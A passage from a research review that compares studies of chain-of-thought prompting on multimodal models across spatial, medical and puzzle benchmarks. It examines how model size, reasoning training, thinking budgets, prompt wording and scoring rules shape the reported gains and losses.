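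The direct prompts are a more plausible explanation. Asking for a single word or phrase probably suppresses nearly all reasoning, while the looser prompt lets the model write a few lines of reasoning before it answers. Ariel and colleagues found that, on text, CoT gains look smaller when the baseline replies already contain reasoning, and the same could happen here. That would shrink a gain toward zero, but it would turn a gain into a loss only if the CoT prompt elicited worse reasoning than the model produces spontaneously, or if the extra tags themselves caused errors.

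Asking for a single word or phrase could also lower the direct score, and so create an apparent gain from chain-of-thought prompting. For example, a model might name an object in its own words when it should pick an option. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 spatial questions, 25 models scored on average 23 points higher when they chose from options than when they wrote the answer themselves. Neither of the two studies with opposite results changed the format that much, but even a small part of such an effect would exceed a change of two or three points.

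The two studies also tested different generations of model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is newer than its Qwen2.5-VL and may describe pictures more accurately, which would leave fewer misreadings for a rationale to build on. Kancheti and colleagues included one Qwen3-VL model, the 8-billion-parameter thinking variant. Its scores on CV-Bench under the two prompts were within 0.6 points of each other, so the loss nearly disappeared. On BLINK, however, it scored 66.70% without the CoT prompt and 59.13% with it.

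This variant is an awkward test case because it normally writes a rationale whatever the prompt. If it did so here, both conditions contained reasoning, and the 7.6-point drop on BLINK comes from the added instructions about thinking and tags. The drop would then show how much prompt wording can change a BLINK score, but it would be weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 70.75% on CV-Bench with direct answers and 66.96% with CoT. Kancheti and colleagues also found that CoT hurts this model on this benchmark, but their scores without CoT were higher, at 77.17% on the two-dimensional part and 83.78% on the three-dimensional part. Any average of those two scores is at least 6 points above 70.75%. This difference between the teams is larger than either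 team's estimate of the overall effect of CoT, which is another reason to be careful with any one laboratory's figures.

The most likely causes of the conflicting results are the newer model and the stricter direct prompt, perhaps in combination. InternVL3-8B is the only model both teams tested, but Wu, Yang and colleagues report its scores on the medical benchmarks and not on CV-Bench or BLINK. Neither team used the other's prompts. Running Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL-Instruct under both pairs of prompts, with one scoring method, would take little effort and would separate the effects of model and prompt. Until someone does that, the spatial losses are best treated as a result about models of the Qwen2.5-VL generation.

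The clash matters less for the medical results. Wu, Yang and colleagues used the same two prompts on the general and medical benchmarks, yet the same model gained accuracy on one set and lost it on the other. The prompts alone cannot explain that difference, but the kind of image or the question format could.

### Other medical comparisons

Ophthalmology Times' *Reasoning prompts sharpen multimodal AI on bilingual ophthalmology exam questions* (2026) describes a study that seems to contradict the losses on medical images. A team at Zhejiang University gave three models 316 exam questions on eye disease, 175 in English and 141 in Chinese, each with a clinical description and an image. The team tested each model with and without a reasoning prompt and published the results in the British Journal of Ophthalmology in June 2026.

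All three models scored higher with the reasoning prompt in both English and Chinese. ChatGPT-5 rose from 20.77 to 23.97 on the English questions and from 19.95 to 22.00 on the Chinese ones. MiniCPM-V 4.5 rose from 10.83 to 12.60 in English and from 11.05 to 13.30 in Chinese. The third model, listed as CLM-V, rose from 14.97 to 16.07 in English and from 9.03 to 10.27 in Chinese.

These numbers are what the study calls AI-assisted total scores, not percentages of correct answers. They appear to come from an automated rubric that covers accuracy, data synthesis, logic, option analysis and safety. A reply that lays out its reasoning can earn more points for logic and option analysis, even if the final answer is the same. The gains therefore do not conflict with the accuracy losses that Wu, Yang and colleagues measured. The automated grader scored the replies higher, but it remains unclear how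 many more questions the models got right.

The same group published a second study weeks later that does report accuracy. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal large language models for differential diagnosis of high myopia*, used the records of 100 patients with severe short-sightedness, half of whom also had glaucoma. The two are hard to tell apart because severe short-sightedness can change the optic nerve in ways that resemble glaucoma. Each model received retinal photographs, retinal scan reports and, for nearly all patients, visual-field test results. It then had to decide whether the patient had glaucoma.

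| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Change in points | Glaucoma cases detected, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 83 | 78 | −5 | 43 → 45 | 10 → 17 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 75 | 69 | −6 | 45 → 45 | 20 → 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 73 | +8 | 15 → 23 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49 | 75 | +26 | 16 → 35 | 17 → 10 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy for two models and lowered it for two. Only Qwen3.5-Plus's 26-point gain was statistically significant, and its direct answers were no more accurate than a coin toss. The other three changes each amount to a difference of five to eight patients, and each model answered only once per patient in each condition.

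The last two columns show that reasoning affected the models differently. GPT-5.4 rarely diagnosed glaucoma when it answered directly, and reasoning made it do so somewhat more often without producing any false alarms. Gemini and Kimi already detected most of the glaucoma cases, and for them reasoning mainly added false alarms. Reasoning may make a model more likely to diagnose glaucoma when it sees suspicious signs, which would help a model that misses too many cases and hurt one that already diagnoses it too often.

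Yin and colleagues tested the models' built-in reasoning rather than a CoT prompt, switching it on or off through the developer interface while keeping the prompt the same. The inputs also contained printed measurements and color-coded charts from the examination equipment, so the models could get much of their evidence by reading reports. The result is therefore better evidence about current reasoning modes than about CoT prompting on medical images.

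Two eye specialists also rated the replies for logic, knowledge and use of evidence, without knowing which model or setting had produced them. Both gave Qwen3.5-Plus much higher marks with reasoning. For Gemini and Kimi, one specialist gave lower marks with reasoning and the other gave slightly higher ones. The specialists therefore did not see the uniform improvement measured with the automated rubric in the examination study, although the tasks and models differ.

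In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) report a clear null result for chain-of-thought prompting. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the images and a short medical history for 286 cases from a long-running quiz in the journal *Radiology*, and asked for the most probable diagnosis. One version of the prompt added "Please think step by step". Three radiologists judged the answers, so scoring did not depend on matching text to a reference.

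The researchers ran each case three times for each of eight combinations of patient race and sex. Averaged over these combinations, the step-by-step prompt changed accuracy by no more than a quarter of a percentage point for any of the three models. GPT-5 stayed at about 50%, Claude at 25% and Gemini at 26%. The basic prompt did not forbid reasoning, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the two conditions may have been nearly the same. The added phrase is probably of little use with these models, but the study cannot show whether reasoning itself helps in radiology.

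The best evidence for a benefit comes from a study of blood cell images. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models from late 2024 on 177 microscope images that Taiwanese laboratories had used to check their staff's skills. The study compared a simple prompt for the diagnosis with a two-step prompt, in which the model first described the size, shape, color and internal structure of what it saw and then made a diagnosis from that description.

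On the 78 blood smears, the two-step prompt raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 70.5% (seven more images) and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 64.1% to 72.4%. No whole number of images out of 78 gives 72.4%, so there may be a small reporting error or a few missing images. On urine samples and parasites, the gain was under 2 points, and some of the weaker models did worse. Yang and colleagues think a wrong description can mislead the diagnosis that follows, and Wu, Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about other medical images.

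Telling blood cells apart is largely a perception task, so judging by the medical benchmarks, CoT should have hurt accuracy. Two parts of the design may have prevented this. The researchers marked the cell in question with an arrow, so the models didn't have to find it. The two-step prompt also named the features to look at, several of which, such as internal structure, distinguish one type of blood cell from another. A general instruction to reason step by step provides neither kind of help. The gain was measured for two models on 78 images, with one reply per image, and the researchers did not test a prompt that named the features without asking for a written description.

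## Comparisons across model sizes and models trained to reason

Most of the open models that lost accuracy with CoT on spatial and medical images have between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they may be too small to benefit. Early work on text found gains from CoT only above roughly 100 billion parameters. For visual questions, the usual source of the claim that only large models benefit is *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan, 2024), which concludes that CoT beats direct answering only for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the largest model in its CoT comparison, and does worse for smaller ones.

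### Written scenes in place of images

Nagar and colleagues used two sets of computer-generated scenes. CLEVR shows simple shapes, and PTR shows furniture whose parts differ in color. Each picture comes with a complete written record of the scene. For the comparison behind the claim, the researchers gave language models this record instead of the picture. One CLEVR record lists the color, size, shape, material and coordinates of five objects, and which objects are to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind each other. One question is whether anything else has the same shape as the big metallic object. The direct prompt requires a one-word answer. The CoT prompt adds "Let's think step by step" and asks for a one-word answer at the end.

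The appendix also reports CoT results for two BLIP-2 models, which did receive the images. BLIP-2 joins an image encoder to Flan-T5, a family of language models from Google.

| Model | Billions of parameters, as listed | Input | CLEVR, direct → CoT (%) | PTR, direct → CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.35 | Written scene | 9.6 → 8.6 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| GPT | 1.3 | Written scene | 17.6 → 12.8 | 15.0 → 5.3 |
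| GPT | 6.7 | Written scene | 29.7 → 12.5 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | Written scene | 40.9 → 45.8 | 46.2 → 48.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 | Written scene | 46.4 → 36.1 | 53.1 → 37.5 |
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL | 3 | Image | 39.6 → 13.8 | 33.7 → 7.1 |
| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XXL | 11 | Image | 40.3 → 28.3 | 35.2 → 22.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 4.9 points on CLEVR and 2.5 on PTR with CoT. Flan-T5-XXL, about a sixteenth of its size, scored higher on both datasets when it answered directly. The models come from different developers and were trained differently, so size is only one of several possible reasons why CoT helped one and hurt the other.

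The GPT rows look like a cleaner comparison, but they include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the three small models score below the 36.9% expected from random guessing on CLEVR under both prompts. A model that scores far below chance is mostly failing to give a usable answer. Nagar and colleagues print several such replies from the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5. One repeated the question, another looped through a list of objects, calling each one a cube, and a third said that the green and brown objects were both cubes, which the researchers describe as correct but in the wrong format. They also observed that larger models followed the required format much better, so the apparent effect of size on reasoning may be partly an effect of size on following instructions.

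GPT-3.5-Turbo's clearest gains came on counting questions in CLEVR and arithmetic questions in PTR. Jin and colleagues found that CoT lowered counting accuracy by 4.8 points when the input was images. The difference makes sense because a written scene already lists every object, while a model given a picture has to find the objects first.

CoT lowered the accuracy of both BLIP-2 models by 12 to 26.5 points. The larger model lost less, which Nagar and colleagues take as a sign that the ability to use CoT grows with scale. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the smaller model's 13.8% on CLEVR is again far below chance. CoT therefore did not help any model in the study that was given the image, although Nagar and colleagues did not run GPT-4V, their strongest vision-language model, with CoT.

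### Size within one family

A fairer test compares models of the same family and generation, which share most of their design and training and so differ mainly in size. It also has to compare how much CoT changes each model's score, because larger models usually score higher with or without it. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* reports that scores on its benchmark, VisReason, rise from 3.7% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL thinking model to 26.7% for the 235-billion-parameter version. Every model there received a CoT-style prompt, so the rise shows that larger models are better at the questions but doesn't show whether they gain more from CoT.

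Kancheti and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial questions, which is close to a fair test of whether model size changes the effect of CoT. With CoT, the models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters lost an average of 2.6, 3.0 and 2.6 points, and their accuracy fell on ten, eleven and twelve of the thirteen benchmarks respectively. The largest model therefore lost as much on average as the smallest. Its largest drop was on V\*Bench, from 78.0% to 67.5%, or 20 of 191 questions. The study also included InternVL and LLaVA models of different sizes, but the models in each pair belong to different generations, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size.

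Jin and colleagues found that CoT tended to help larger models and often lowered the accuracy of smaller ones on two of their twelve tasks, logical and algorithmic puzzles. Their fourteen models include three sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 and two of Gemma-3, so the pattern does not depend only on comparing unrelated models. Its exact strength is uncertain because each task had 200 items and each model answered once per prompt.

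Model size might matter for algorithmic puzzles because, after reading the image, a model has to apply a rule repeatedly without losing track, and larger models are probably better at that. In one puzzle, a grid of nine cells contains fresh kiwis and one rotten one, and every minute the rot spreads to neighboring fruit. The model has to say how many minutes pass until no fresh kiwi is left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, listed the contents of each cell, updated the list for minutes one and two, and correctly answered 2. Judging which of two objects is closer to the camera involves no such steps, so a larger model has less to gain from writing out its reasoning.

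The evidence suggests that larger models benefit more from CoT on puzzles with many steps, but that increasing size up to 72 billion parameters does not remove the losses on spatial questions. The parameter counts of the commercial models in these studies are not public, so their results cannot show whether these patterns hold at larger sizes.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Training a model to reason might achieve what increasing its size does not. Testing this requires comparing a reasoning model with its base model, the ordinary model its developers started from. Comparisons of unrelated models are hard to interpret. *Seeing Is Solving*, for instance, gave three reasoning and three non-reasoning models 376 school mathematics problems that can't be solved without their figures. The best reasoning models scored in the mid-50s and the non-reasoning models between the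 mid-30s and low 40s, but the reasoning models may also have been better at reading figures.

Kancheti and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and report that seven failed to beat it on the thirteen spatial benchmarks. That count uses the base model's score without CoT, 62.68%. The base model scored lower with CoT, 59.68%, so using that score as the baseline changes the comparison.

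| Reasoning model | Average with its own reasoning prompt (%) | Average without it (%) | Own prompt, against base without CoT (points) | Own prompt, against base with CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 62.85 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| ThinkLite | 62.61 | 62.74 | −0.1 | +2.9 |
| GThinker | 62.52 | 39.38 | −0.2 | +2.8 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11 | 62.60 | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99 | 62.18 | −1.7 | +1.3 |
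| ViGoRL | 60.68 | 62.52 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86 | 59.60 | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88 | 47.84 | −15.8 | −12.8 |

Of the eight reasoning models, only Vision-G1 beat the base model's direct answers, by 0.6 points. Two of the other seven fell short by less than 0.2 points, which is a tie for practical purposes. Six of the eight beat the base model when it also used CoT. For these six, training seems to have recovered between a third and all of the accuracy that the base model lost with the CoT prompt. The comparison with direct answers gives little reason to choose a reasoning model for spatial questions, but the comparison with CoT suggests that training improved the rationales in most of the models.

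R1-Onevision scored 54.2% on V\*Bench, compared with 79.1% for its base model, and 58.0% on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, compared with 83.8%. It did no better without its reasoning prompt, so its training seems to have damaged its general ability with images.

Kancheti and colleagues point out that the developers of these models mostly reported results on mathematics benchmarks, so weak spatial results are not very surprising. But ViGoRL and TreeVGR were trained for spatial reasoning and still averaged below the base model. TreeVGR's results varied widely by benchmark. It scored 9.1 points above the base model on MindCube, which tests reasoning across several views, and 8.6 points below it on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench.

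Six of the eight models also did slightly better, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, when the prompt did not ask them to reason. GThinker was the main exception, falling 23 points. Without its usual prompt, it often wrote blank lines until it reached the length limit, so the fall reflects this output failure and does not show that reasoning improved its score by 23 points.

Jin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across their twelve perception and reasoning tasks. Five open reasoning models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, improved only marginally on their base models overall. Jin and colleagues suspect that training mainly on mathematics problems did little for other abilities. But Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking gained substantially over Gemini-2.0-Flash on the reasoning tasks, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. There were 200 puzzles, so accuracy should change in steps of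 half a point, and the 24.7 figure may leave out a few items. A gain of nearly 50 puzzles is still far too large to be due to chance, though part of it may come from other changes in training, as with any such pair.

VisReason also includes one matched pair, the ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 18.8% and 19.0%. The thinking version scored 10 points higher on three-dimensional spatial questions and 8 points higher on finding a target and drawing a box around it, but 9 points lower on combining clues from text and picture. Both versions received a CoT-style prompt, so the comparison shows the effect of the thinking version's extra training when both models reason in writing.

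### CoT prompts for models that already reason

Kancheti and colleagues also added a CoT prompt to OpenAI models that reason without being asked, and tested them on the same spatial benchmarks.

| Model | Average without CoT prompt (%) | Average with CoT prompt (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 65.6 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4 | 67.8 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 69.0 | −0.65 |
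| GPT-5-mini | 69.8 | 69.9 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | 60.6 | −1.23 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini are not trained to reason before answering. The three GPT-5 models reason internally under either prompt, so their changes in accuracy between prompts are almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps with spatial questions. Kancheti and colleagues do not state the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long these models reason and could affect accuracy more than the prompt does.

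One proposed explanation for why OpenAI's models avoid larger losses is that their rationales are concise. GPT-5-mini's rationales were about 350 characters long, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. This explanation is weak because OpenAI does not show users its models' full internal reasoning, so the 350 characters are probably only the visible part.

The most careful test of CoT prompts on reasoning models used only text. Meincke and colleagues ran each of 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times per prompt. They compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct prompt that told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking". The step-by-step prompt raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while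 Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

Over 25 runs per question, average accuracy rose for the ordinary models, but the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right every time fell by 17.2 percentage points, or 34 questions. CoT helped on hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on easy ones. Image studies that ask each question once cannot measure this trade-off, which may matter more than the average to a user who needs the same right answer every time.

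### Changing how much a model thinks

In newer models, researchers can switch thinking on or off, or set its length, without changing the weights. This is a better test of reasoning than adding a prompt to a model that already reasons, and fairer than comparing a reasoning model with a separately trained model.

On VisReason, GPT-5-mini scored 28.1% at low effort, 31.8% at medium and 33.2% at high, so most of the gain came from the first increase. Results by category often contradict the rule that reasoning helps with inference and hurts perception. Accuracy on pattern counting rose from 15.2% to 37.0%. That is only 10 more correct answers out of about 46 questions, but it contrasts with the losses with CoT prompts. Accuracy fell from 15.0% to 8.0% on Sudoku, which depends heavily on inference, and from 30.8% to 26.9% on three-dimensional spatial questions.

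*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested twelve open models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, GLM and Kimi families with and without thinking. The questions were about objects made of 10 to 15 cubes, shown from two opposite sides. With up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, average accuracy rose by 13.9 points on counting an object's colors and by 13.8 on judging whether the object fits into a container. Accuracy fell on counting the cubes and stayed near zero on giving the exact number of cubes of every color (0.7% without thinking and 1.0% with it), a task on which people scored 93.3%.

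The paper's examples show models listing the colors they see or comparing dimensions, which are easy steps to write down. Cubes of the same color look alike and can hide behind one another, so a written list of cubes may be no more reliable than a quick estimate. Allowing more than 1,024 tokens made cube counting even worse. But the thinking condition also used prompts that broke each task into steps, so the gains and losses reflect the combined effect of thinking and prompt.

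In the largest test, *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen open models with and without thinking on tasks such as recognizing hateful memes, reading charts and judging medical images. Without thinking, the prompt stopped where the answer would start, and the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option. The models therefore could not write any reasoning before answering, which makes this baseline as strict as the forced one that Ariel and colleagues used on text. With thinking, each model first wrote one rationale of up to 2,048 tokens, and the researchers then read the probabilities in the same way.

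Thinking raised the accuracy of the best of these models on images by at least about 5 points. Without thinking, the most accurate of them trailed the leading specialized model, which is trained to return probabilities immediately without writing, by 4.9 points. With thinking, the strongest slightly overtook it. Many of these tasks mainly test perception, so this is good evidence, at least for the best open models, against a general rule that reasoning harms perception. The gains might be smaller compared with an ordinary short answer, though, because a model that isn't allowed to write anything could be at a disadvantage.

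For most of the thirteen models, thinking also made the probabilities worse. Lin and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability of each option and the truth:

Brier score = Σ (p(option) − t(option))²

Here t is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, for full confidence in the right answer, to 2, for full confidence in a wrong one. In an invented example with two options, a model answers directly, gives its choice a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its average score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. After thinking, it is right 74% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its average score rises to about 0.26 × 1.96 = 0.51, which is worse despite the higher accuracy. A rationale that ends in a firm conclusion probably encourages this kind of overconfidence. For a content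 filter that passes doubtful cases to a person, the overconfidence could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Few results are available for the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), an evaluation by a company that sells computer-vision tools, reports averages over three runs. Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9% at low effort and 94.0% at high effort, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 92.3% and 93.6%. Individual runs differ in steps of about two thirds of a point, which suggests roughly 150 questions, so each gain is about two questions. GPT-6.2 Sol's three high-effort runs ranged from 92.7% to 94.7%, a wider spread than its average gain. Both models make so few errors at low effort that even a real benefit from longer thinking would be hard to see on this benchmark.

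## Studies that change the wording of the prompt

Every effect of CoT described above is the difference between the scores of two particular prompts, so rewording either prompt can change it. For example, Kancheti and colleagues' study of spatial questions reports scores for two of the eight open reasoning models with both the developers' own CoT prompt and the plain one that the ordinary models received.

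| Model | Own CoT prompt (%) | Plain CoT prompt (%) | No CoT prompt (%) | Effect of CoT, own prompt (points) | Effect of CoT, plain prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GThinker | 62.52 | 59.57 | 39.38 | +23.1 | +20.2 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 62.06 | 62.85 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

GThinker's own prompt is much longer than the plain one. It tells the model to tag each visual clue it relies on and to check, before concluding, that the clues support the reasoning. GThinker scored 2.95 points lower with the plain prompt. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dropped by a similar amount, 3.0 points, when Kancheti and colleagues added a CoT prompt.

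The CoT prompt also affects what the study seems to show about training. GThinker beats its base model's CoT score by 2.8 points with its own prompt but trails it by 0.1 with the plain prompt. Of the eight, only Vision-G1 beat the base model's direct answers, and it would not have done so with the plain prompt. Its changes are small enough to be due to chance, but so are many of the differences that researchers report as effects of CoT.

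Without a CoT prompt, GThinker's accuracy fell 23 points, from 62.52 to 39.38, because of the blank replies described earlier. If its usable replies were about as accurate as they were with the prompt, roughly 37% of its replies were unusable, since 39.38 is 63% of 62.52. A fair baseline for this model would need a prompt that reliably gets an answer.

Most models lost accuracy with CoT in the spatial study and in the medical study by Wu, Yang and colleagues. This agreement makes it unlikely that one odd model caused the result in either study. However, the ordinary models in each study all received the same two prompts, and a pair worded differently might have given a different result.

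### Several wordings on one benchmark

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 prompts on ten models. Their benchmarks were MMStar (1,500 multiple-choice questions about single images), MMMU-Pro (1,730 exam questions from 30 subjects) and MVBench (questions about videos). Four of the prompts ask for reasoning:

- One tells the model to think step by step.
- Another asks for two distinct approaches and a comparison of their results.
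- A third asks the model to analyze the image, abstract the key concepts and reason from them.
- The last asks it to work through the question in manageable parts, summarizing as it goes.

Several other prompts ask for the answer letter in different ways. The table compares these with the four CoT prompts on MMStar for the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Prompt without a request to reason | GPT-4o (%) | Gain from CoT, lowest to highest of four wordings (points) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Gain from CoT, lowest to highest of four wordings (points) |
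|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Respond only with" the letter | 51.0 | +11.5 to +13.8 | 53.1 | +7.8 to +9.9 |
| "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly" | 53.5 | +9.0 to +11.3 | 51.5 | +9.4 to +11.5 |
| Answer in the format "Answer:" plus the letter | 57.8 | +4.7 to +7.0 | 52.4 | +8.5 to +10.6 |
| Put "Answer:" plus the letter on the last line of the response | 62.3 | +0.2 to +2.5 | 63.1 | −2.2 to −0.1 |

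CoT therefore added between 0.2 and 13.8 points to GPT-4o's score, depending mostly on the wording of the prompt without CoT. The last prompt in the table never mentions reasoning, but it allows text before the final line. Both models probably used that text to reason, as many models did on text questions when Ariel and colleagues asked them for the answer alone. The pattern was the same on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the direct prompt, 66.2% with the last-line prompt and between 64.6% and 68.0% with the four CoT prompts.

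For these two models, being allowed to write before answering seems to matter much more than being told to reason. Both models date from 2024, and newer commercial models that reason internally may respond differently.

The eight open models gained little or nothing from CoT on MMStar, and most of them lost a lot with at least one wording.

| Open model | Direct (%) | CoT, lowest to highest of four wordings (%) | Effect of CoT (points) |
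|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.5 | 59.0 to 61.3 | −2.5 to −0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0 | 53.9 to 56.2 | −2.1 to +0.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 (8B) | 52.9 | 40.3 to 52.3 | −12.6 to −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.7 | 44.1 to 50.7 | −5.6 to +1.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 55.9 | 48.0 to 55.7 | −7.9 to −0.2 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 | 37.8 to 46.1 | −12.2 to −3.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 | 51.1 to 62.6 | −11.4 to +0.1 |
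| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 | 59.5 to 68.0 | −9.0 to −0.5 |

The gap between the best and worst CoT wording is more than six points for six of the eight. Randomness between runs cannot explain gaps that large, because the open models' scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points over three runs. Asking for two approaches produced the lowest CoT score for seven of the eight.

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning does not improve the accuracy of open models. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the CoT prompts for these models appear to end by telling the model to respond only with the answer letter. A model that obeys cannot write out a rationale, and a model asked to outline two approaches but give only a letter has contradictory instructions. The study therefore mostly tests the effect of asking models to think silently. *Seeing and Solving Are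 Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similarly poor results with a different prompt, which pointed models to the two values they needed but still allowed only the answer. Four models did worse than with the ordinary direct prompt, and Qwen3.5 gained one point.

Many rewordings make little difference. On MMStar, GPT-4o's score moved by at most 1.7 points when Ismithdeen and colleagues misspelled the direct instruction, scrambled its grammar or punctuation, or put it in capitals. The large shifts came mainly from prompts that changed how much the model could write or the role it was told to play. Telling GPT-4o to act as a careless student, for instance, cut its score to 28.3%.

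### How scoring turns format into accuracy

A direct prompt that requires a single word or phrase, like the one in the medical study, removes the rationale and also fixes the form of the answer. It can therefore score higher than a CoT prompt even if the model reaches the same conclusions under both.

In an invented example, a model can answer 700 of 1,000 open-ended questions correctly with either prompt. The reference answer to one question is "pleural effusion". The model writes exactly that with the direct prompt, but with the CoT prompt it reasons for a paragraph and then answers "Fluid has collected around the lung", which means the same thing. On a few other questions, the rationale reaches the token limit before the model gives an answer.

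| | Direct prompt | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can answer | 700 | 700 |
| Replies that reach the token limit before the answer | 0 | 10 |
| Correct answers in different words from the reference | 5 | 30 |
| Correct according to exact matching | 695 | 660 |
| Correct according to a model judge | 700 | 690 |

CoT lowers measured accuracy by 3.5 points when a program looks for an exact match, and by 1 point when a language model judges meaning. The 1-point loss disappears with a higher token limit. Losses of these sizes are common in the literature, and some, like most of the loss in *VidNum*, seem to come from unreadable replies.

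The model judge that Kancheti and colleagues used gives no credit for replies such as "I don't know" or "Cannot determine". A model that has to pick a letter will guess instead, and on a question with four options a guess is right a quarter of the time. If CoT leads a model to give such replies on 4% of questions where it would otherwise have guessed, its accuracy falls by about 1 point. Some prompts in the study prevent this. For example, one reasoning model's own prompt tells it to choose the most relevant option when the answer is unclear. The plain CoT prompt has no such instruction.

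Ismithdeen and colleagues used a program to find the answer letter in each response and, if that failed, had GPT-4o mini infer it. In a manual check of two models, the extracted letter matched a person's reading in at least 99.3% of cases. Extraction errors are therefore too rare to explain the large gaps between wordings, at least for those two models. However, the researchers also left out questions that GPT-4o refused to answer on safety grounds. If one wording leads to more refusals than another, the two scores cover slightly different sets of questions.

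Researchers can check for format effects by rescoring the same replies under a different rule. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* does this for a method that trains a model to write an intermediate "state" before its answer. On a benchmark of questions about charts, the method beat three alternatives by 5.9 to 15.8 points. When the researchers scored only the answer, regardless of whether the extra state field was valid, no margin changed by more than 0.3 points. Formatting therefore explains almost none of the advantage. Wu, Yang and colleagues report no such check for their medical results.

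### Rewording the question itself

Researchers have also reworded the question but not the request for an answer. These studies did not test CoT, but they show how much a model's answers can change when the meaning of the question stays the same. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied eleven changes to the questions or images of seven multiple-choice datasets and tested 22 open models, from the 1-billion-parameter InternVL2 to versions with about 40 billion parameters. Six of the changes leave the correct answer the same, while the other five alter it, for example by negating the question or swapping two pictures.

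Their accuracy scores are calibrated, which means that they measure how far a model gets from random guessing to a perfect score:

calibrated score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A calibrated accuracy of 0 is as good as guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also calibrate consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer before and after a change.

| Change | Example | Calibrated accuracy | Calibrated consistency with the original |
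|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Which animal has longer fur?" | 0.49 | |
| Question as an instruction | "State which animal has longer fur." | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Shorter question | "Which fur is longer?" | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Longer question | "In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?" | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blurred image | | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brighter image | | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | | 0.44 | 0.67 |

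Lengthening the question changed the models' answers about as often as brightening the picture. Six of the seven datasets have two options per question, so chance is 50%, and the drop in calibrated accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 is a drop of only 3.5 points in raw accuracy, from about 74.5% to 71%. But a calibrated consistency of 0.63 means that around 18 or 19 answers in every 100 changed. With two options, each changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so about 11 became wrong and 7 or 8 became right. These discordant items would exist even if average accuracy had not changed.

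The numbers are averages over models and datasets, so the conversion is approximate. A language model reworded the questions and may have slightly changed the meaning of some. Larger models were more consistent. Average consistency across all the changes rose from 0.31 for the smallest InternVL2 to 0.71 for the largest.

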